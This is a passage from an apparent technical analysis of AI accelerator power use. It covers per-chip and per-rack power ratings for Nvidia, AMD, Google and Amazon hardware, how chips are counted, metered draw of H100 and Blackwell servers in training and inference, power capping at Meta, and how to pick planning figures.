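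Power per chip is even less certain for Kyber, Nvidia's planned rack for the later Rubin Ultra chip. The 600 kW figure comes from Introl, which attributes it to "Vera Rubin NVL144", once the name of the 72-GPU Rubin rack. But 600 kW would give each GPU in that rack 8.3 kW, several times the chip's maximum, so the figure more plausibly refers to Kyber. If Kyber holds 144 GPUs, each gets about 4.2 kW. In October 2025, Sun's personal comparison of Nvidia systems listed Rubin Ultra with four dies per package, up from two in Rubin. That would be only 1.0 kW per die, against 1.6 kW for Rubin on Max-P, so at least one of these figures may be out of date.

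### What counts as one chip

Each GPU in a GB200 rack combines two dies, or single pieces of silicon, in one package. The same rack can be counted as 144 dies, 72 GPUs or 36 superchips. According to Chu and colleagues, Nvidia called its Rubin rack NVL144 while it was counting dies, then renamed it NVL72 in late December 2025 when it went back to counting packages. Introl gives 1,200 W "per Superchip" for the GB200, but that is the rating of one GPU, and less than half the superchip's rating. "B200" is also ambiguous, since the version in eight-GPU servers is rated at 1,000 W and the one in GB200 racks at 1,200 W.

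Epoch AI finds that a company announcing "50,000 GB200 NVL72 chips" usually means 50,000 GPUs. The building's power can help confirm this. For one building at OpenAI and Oracle's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI has six estimates of facility power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. That is 2.94 kW per GPU if the building holds 50,000 GPUs. If it held 50,000 superchips, with two GPUs each, each GPU would get 1.47 kW, less than its share of the rack's rating. If it held 50,000 racks of 72 GPUs, each GPU would get 41 W.

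The 2.94 kW is almost exactly what Epoch AI's multiplier of 2.44 gives for a GB200, and Abilene uses air-cooled chillers, which fit the higher peak PUE of 1.4. But this is weak confirmation, because the 50,000 is an illustrative count. Epoch AI cites the 2024 impact report of Crusoe, a company involved in the site, for information on the number of GPUs, but doesn't give the number in its methodology. Some of its six estimates also come from its own chip model, which already includes the 1.74. Without a separate count, 147 MW could equally mean about 58,500 GPUs at a peak PUE of 1.2.

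Reported capacities can also be too imprecise for this kind of check. Like Pilz and colleagues, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues give a capacity of about 300 MW for xAI's first Colossus site, but they count about 30,000 GB200s there in addition to the 200,000 H100s and H200s. At their rated power, the servers alone would need about 310 MW (treating the H200s as H100s), not counting any external network or cooling.

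### Power per unit of computing

Forecasts of total computing often use H100-equivalents, so the power per chip has to be divided by the chip's performance. Epoch AI compares chips by their dense 8-bit performance, which leaves out the doubling in Nvidia's data sheets that assumes half the values are zero. It chose 8 bits because it believes most frontier training runs use that format. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on this measure and the GB200 performs 5,000 trillion, so one GB200 GPU is 2.53 H100-equivalents.

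| Chip | H100-equivalents | IT power per H100-equivalent, kW | Facility power at peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.00 | 1.39 | 1.67–1.94 |
| GB200 | 2.53 | 0.83 | 0.99–1.16 |
| GB300 | 2.53 | 0.93 | 1.11–1.30 |
| Vera Rubin, Max-P | About 8.8 | 0.41 | 0.49–0.58 |

The GB200 needs about 50% more IT power per chip than the H100 but about 40% less per unit of computing. At the lower PUE, its power per H100-equivalent matches Aschenbrenner's constant 1 kW. Dean's 0.7 kW for 2026 is between the figures for the GB200 and Rubin, which is reasonable because Blackwell racks still make up most of Nvidia's newly installed hardware that year.

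Although power per H100-equivalent has generally fallen, it is higher for the GB300 than for the GB200, because the GB300 has the same 8-bit performance and a higher power rating. The GB300 improves on the GB200 in memory and in 4-bit performance, which is 50% higher and mainly useful for running models after training.

Rubin's large improvement also depends on the number format. Chu and colleagues put its performance at about 3.5 times the GB200's at 4 and 8 bits, but only 1.6 times at 16 bits. At 16 bits, Rubin on Max-P needs about 0.90 kW of IT power per H100-equivalent, slightly more than the GB200's 0.83 kW. Forecasting that power per H100-equivalent will halve with Rubin therefore means assuming that developers will train at 8 bits or fewer.

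### Google, Amazon and AMD

AMD, like Nvidia, publishes power ratings for its GPUs. Chen and colleagues give 1,400 W for AMD's MI355X and 1,000 W for Nvidia's B200. Multiplying the MI355X's rating by Epoch AI's factor of 1.74 gives an estimate of 2.44 kW of IT power. Adding the B200's 710 W for everything besides the GPU instead gives 2.11 kW, if SemiAnalysis's figures are IT power and AMD's servers resemble Nvidia's.

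Google and Amazon design their chips largely for their own data centers and generally publish performance and memory but not a TDP or a server power rating. Estimates for TPUs and Trainium therefore require assumptions about both chip power and overhead. Epoch AI uses the GB200's overhead of 1.74 for every maker other than Nvidia.

The ratio of IT power to chip rating varies even among Nvidia's chips. It is 1.98 for the H100 and about 1.6 to 1.7 for Rubin, assuming the same IT overhead as the GB200. If the ratio for TPU and Trainium servers is in that range, using 1.74 would make the chip count wrong by up to about 14%. It could be outside that range, because Google and Amazon choose their own networks and their own ratio of CPUs to accelerators. A low-power chip with a full share of CPU and network equipment would have a ratio well above 1.74, while a server with less of that equipment per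 chip could have a ratio below 1.74.

Errors in the other inputs are probably larger. Epoch AI expects a given estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. It also usually has to infer which chips a site contains from what the owner bought in the preceding quarter, so for a Google site that opened in early 2026 it assumes a mix of the sixth and seventh TPU generations. Amazon's sites are harder to estimate because its standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips, have no obvious cooling fans outside, so Epoch AI can't use its cooling model on them. Epoch AI also bases its estimate of how many chips Amazon owns partly on its analysis of Amazon's data centers, so it has to leave that part out to avoid circular reasoning.

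Anthropic's 2025 agreement with Google covers up to a million TPUs and at least a gigawatt of capacity. Dividing the gigawatt by a million gives 1 kW per TPU at the facility. With an overhead of 1.74 and a peak PUE of 1.2, the chip itself would be rated at about 480 W. Google's seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, performs about 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, almost as many as a GB200 GPU, but at that rating it would use only 40% of the power. More likely, the two figures cover different sets of chips. The million is a maximum and could include older, smaller TPUs, while the gigawatt is a minimum and may cover only the first part of the order. The 1 kW figure is therefore a poor basis for estimating chip counts at Google's other sites from their power capacity.

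## What clusters draw in practice compared with their ratings

The estimates so far all start from rated power. When researchers metered H100 servers during training, even the most demanding runs averaged about three-quarters of the rating.

### Metered H100 servers

In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) metered one server with eight H100s at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They trained ResNet, an image classifier, at two batch sizes, and trained a model based on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to answer questions about pictures. They also ran a stress test that loaded the GPUs, CPUs and memory as heavily as possible. Power peaked at 8.42 kW in the Llama run, 17% below the server's 10.2 kW rating, and at 8.48 kW in the stress test.

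*Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined these readings with data from Sustainable Metal Cloud, a cloud company that had submitted power measurements to the industry benchmark MLPerf. The company's training runs used up to 64 servers. The table shows power per server for most of the combined runs, with the Brookhaven idle and stress-test medians for comparison.

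| Workload | Servers | Average, kW | Highest reading, kW | Average as share of 10.2 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 1 | 1.86 (median) | – | 18% |
| ResNet, small batch | 1 | 4.60 | 5.02 | 45% |
| ResNet, large batch | 1 | 5.76 | 6.48 | 56% |
| Llama 70B fine-tuning | 64 | 5.91 | 8.76 | 58% |
| Llama 70B fine-tuning | 1 | 6.78 | 7.32 | 66% |
| GPT-3 175B | 64 | 7.67 | 8.45 | 75% |
| Llama 70B fine-tuning | 8 | 7.73 | 8.73 | 76% |
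| Llama 13B | 1 | 7.79 | 8.42 | 76% |
| Stress test | 1 | 8.43 (median) | 8.48 | 83% |

The 64-server Llama run lasted only about two minutes, so starting up and finishing probably lowered its average. None of the runs supports Nvidia's use of 10.2 kW as an expected average, and SemiAnalysis's assumed 80% is much closer to the measured averages. The highest readings are less certain than the averages because both sources could have missed very short peaks. The cloud company logged power every two seconds, and Brookhaven logged it at intervals of a minute or more.

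Newkirk and colleagues also fitted a formula in which power rises from idle toward a ceiling as each server does more arithmetic per training step:

**server power = 1.86 kW + 6.89 kW × log x ÷ (5.11 + log x)**

Here x is the number of operations per server in one step, and the 6.89 kW applies to language models. The result stays below 8.75 kW, or 86% of the rating, however large x gets. The formula's energy estimates were off by about 11% on average for the runs used to fit it, and by 5% for four others. Estimates made by multiplying the server's rating by the length of the run were off by 37%, and those using only the GPUs' rating were off by 27%. (A figure caption in the same paper gives 42% and 22%.) For a cluster of 20,000 H100s training for 90 days, the estimate is 49 GWh using the formula and 68 GWh using the server rating.

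### Why the server stays below its rating

An individual H100 can draw nearly its full rated power of 700 W. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean peak of 696 W per GPU in a stress test.

Eight GPUs at that level use 5.6 kW, which leaves 2.9 kW for everything else in the Brookhaven server during its stress test. The 10.2 kW rating allows 4.6 kW for the same parts. A rating has to cover the CPUs, memory, fans, drives and network cards all running at their maximum together, which doesn't happen in ordinary jobs. The Llama run drew about as much as a stress test of the GPUs alone, and stressing the CPUs and memory as well added only about 0.5 kW. The fans probably weren't at full speed either, since the room was at 24 °C. The Brookhaven server had different CPUs and less memory than Nvidia's own, but this can't explain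 the whole gap, because the cloud company's servers had Intel CPUs and the full 2 TB of memory and still peaked at 8.76 kW.

Communication lowers the average further. In training, GPUs compute in near lockstep, then exchange results before the next step. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power drops by about 80% within milliseconds during these exchanges. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), compute-heavy phases typically take 55 to 80% of each cycle. A GPU that drew 700 W in those phases and 140 W otherwise would average between 450 and 590 W, or 64 to 84% of its rating. Well-tuned software overlaps communication with computation, which makes the drops shorter or shallower.

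Idle servers still use a good deal of power. Vercellino and colleagues measured 72.5 W per idle H100, about 10% of its rating. The idle Brookhaven server drew 1.86 kW, or 232 W per GPU, because its fans, memory and CPUs kept running. A forecast that allows for idle time should therefore use the server's idle power instead of the chip's.

### Training swings and inference demand

Because the GPUs in a training job pause together, their drops in power add up. *EasyRider* describes a 50,000-GPU job that falls from 35 MW to 7 MW when its GPUs communicate. Newkirk and colleagues extrapolate from their server data to swings of about 24 MW within 20 milliseconds for 80,000 GPUs. That is about 300 W per GPU, compared with 560 W in the *EasyRider* example, which assumes that every chip falls from full power to idle.

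Vercellino and colleagues recorded power draw every tenth of a second during training on servers with four H100s and two CPUs each. Sixteen of these servers together drew between about 12 and 48 kW while training the image generator Stable Diffusion. Their GPUs and CPUs have a combined rating of 56 kW.

The power used for inference, which means running a trained model for users, depends on how many requests arrive. *From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) reports that GPUs draw 80 to 90% of their rating while processing a prompt and 40 to 60% while generating the answer, when they mostly wait for memory. Servers receive requests at different times, so a site's peak is lower than the sum of its servers' peaks. The paper uses a day of Microsoft's production traffic to simulate a site with 240 servers of eight A100s. The simulated site peaked at 0.75 MW and averaged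 0.63 MW, compared with 1.19 MW if every server ran at its rating.

Quiet hours lower an inference server's average power, but a busy one can still draw as much as a server in training. When Vercellino and colleagues served Llama 3 70B from one four-GPU server, power leveled off at about 2.8 kW, or 80% of the combined chip ratings, at 25 prompts a second.

Vercellino and colleagues then used their measurements to simulate a year at a 10 MW site for training and fine-tuning and a 1 MW site for inference. With every server occupied, the training site peaked at 73% of its rated power and the inference site at 80%. When 80% of the servers were occupied on average, the sites averaged 59% and 66% of their rated power. They suggest that owners might be able to install smaller transformers and other electrical equipment if they can show that a site consistently stays below its rating.

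These percentages cover only CPUs and GPUs, so they aren't directly comparable with the 76% for whole servers. The fine-tuning job ran with a batch size of one per GPU and kept moving data to and from CPU memory, so a well-tuned training run would probably use more power. The simulation uses one-minute steps, which hide the fastest power swings, so it is better evidence for energy use than for electrical safety.

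### Blackwell and production fleets

Blackwell GPUs also draw anywhere from well below their rated power to nearly all of it. Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026), in *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, ran image models on servers with eight B200s or B300s and sampled one GPU's power 20 times a second. On a large vision transformer, the B200 averaged 97% of its 1,000 W rating and the B300 averaged 95% of the 1,100 W rating they give for it. On ConvNeXt, another image model, the B300 averaged only 36% and was much slower than the B200. They conclude that the B300 sat idle between many small operations, possibly because its software was immature, so better software could raise its power draw. They measured only GPUs, so their results don't show how close a Blackwell server or rack comes to its rating.

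*Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga et al., 2026) reports rack-level data from Meta's production cluster of 83,000 GB200s. Meta planned to limit each GPU to 960 W, below its rated 1,200 W. It budgeted 49.2 kW for a rack of 36 GPUs, although the components' maximums add up to 72.1 kW. After metering racks in a training test, Meta found that it could raise the GPU limit to 1,020 W and stay close to that budget. Rack power was therefore about 1.37 kW per GPU, compared with 2.0 kW if every component drew its maximum. Part of this gap is due to Meta's cap on GPU power, not to components naturally drawing less than their maximums.

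The whole cluster has a nominal IT budget of 150 MW, or 1.81 kW per GPU. That budget appears to be based on Meta's older allowance of 2.5 MW of IT power for each of 60 main switchboards. Meta planned for 2.7 MW per switchboard in this cluster, which brings the total to 162 MW, or 1.95 kW per GPU. That is 7% below the 2.09 kW derived from Nvidia's ratings, even though Meta's design has twice as many CPUs per GPU as Nvidia's.

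The best evidence for a mixed production fleet comes from *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), which estimated hourly power from 185 days of usage records for 155,410 Alibaba GPUs. Facility power averaged about 56 MW (plausible range 46 to 69 MW), which was 82% of the maximum. Much of the gap between average and maximum reflects growth, since the fleet's power rose 39% over the period. In the last week, the average was about 94% of the six-month maximum. Power varied by only about 6% within a typical day, much less than in the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues. But Li had no meter readings and assumed that GPUs serving users draw at least 43% of their rating even when they do little work. That assumption makes the estimated load flatter.

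### Planning at the rating or below it

The physical case for planning at the rating is strongest for training, because GPUs working in lockstep reach their peaks together. Vercellino and colleagues cite earlier measurements from cloud data centers showing about 3% headroom in training and about 21% in inference. *Lit Silicon* (2025) describes training as using nearly all the power provided for it. These findings are compatible with the 76% average because that average includes the pauses, while the equipment has to carry the peaks.

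Contracts and safety are also reasons to provide more power capacity than a cluster usually draws. A landlord who has promised a tenant 10 MW must be able to deliver it, even if the tenant usually draws less. If an overload trips a breaker, everything behind it can lose power, which usually costs more than some spare capacity. A cluster's workload can also change after the site is built, and a more efficient program may draw more power by keeping the chips busier.

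However, planning at the rating leaves capacity unused, which is expensive when companies are waiting for grid connections. Brookhaven supplies 70 kW to racks of five H100 servers rated at 51 kW in total. Latif and colleagues point out that a sixth server would fit without reducing the intended safety margin, because six servers at the measured peak also need about 51 kW.

Operators respond with power capping, which limits how much power chips or servers may draw, and oversubscription, which means installing more equipment than the ratings would allow. *A Theory of Probabilistic Power Provisioning for Data Centers* (2026) calls oversubscription the main way the industry improves its use of power capacity, and reports that a capping system at Google increased oversubscription by 9 to 25%. Meta estimated that the same power could support 86,000 GB200s at 960 W each or 74,000 at 1,200 W. Each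 GPU would be slightly slower at 960 W, but the cluster would do about 11% more work.

Power capping works because breakers tolerate brief overloads. Meta's main switchboards can carry 1.2 times their rated power for about 45 seconds. Its control software averages power over seven seconds and starts lowering GPU power limits when a switchboard or panel reaches 97% of its limit. In training, one slow GPU holds up the whole job, so Meta spreads the cuts across many GPUs. If the controller fails, each server returns to a power limit that is safe for the whole site.

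Inference leaves more room below the rating, but how much depends on traffic. In the simulation by Wilkins and colleagues, a row limited to 600 kW could hold 23 racks at their rating or 57 at their simulated load. That result assumes requests reach different racks largely independently. Fewer racks would fit if demand rose everywhere at once.

Meta also runs software that fills pauses in training with dummy calculations, using up to about 800 W per GPU. This protects the grid from sudden swings but raises average power, so a cluster that uses it may draw more than the H100 measurements suggest.

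### Choosing a number for the H100

An H100 site running demanding training draws roughly 1.3 kW per GPU on average. Each server averages 76% of its 10.2 kW rating, or 7.75 kW, which is about 970 W per GPU. Adding 9% for external switches, storage and management servers, as in Nvidia's design, brings IT power to 1.06 kW per GPU. Multiplying by a PUE of 1.25 gives the facility total. This estimate is illustrative, since nobody measured the whole chain at one site.

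It also assumes that the cluster trains all year. If the servers were idle for a tenth of the time, the average would fall to about 1.2 kW.

- **Grid connection:** Use facility capacity, which is 1.74 kW per H100 at the rating and a peak PUE of 1.25. With the highest metered server power, 8.76 kW, the figure falls to about 1.5 kW. A utility should rely on this lower figure only if the operator enforces a power limit.
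- **Annual energy forecast:** Use average draw and an annual PUE. At 1.3 kW, an H100 accounts for about 11.6 MWh a year. An inference site needs its own estimate of how busy the servers are.
- **Chip count from a power bill:** Divide average power by average draw per chip. A site that uses 876 GWh a year averages 100 MW, enough for about 76,000 H100s in constant training. Dividing by the 1.74 kW capacity figure would give only 57,500.

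The same bill could also come from a larger cluster that is often idle. If the bill lists the site's highest demand as well as its energy use, dividing that demand by the peak power per chip gives a second estimate of the number of chips, which depends less on how often the cluster was idle.
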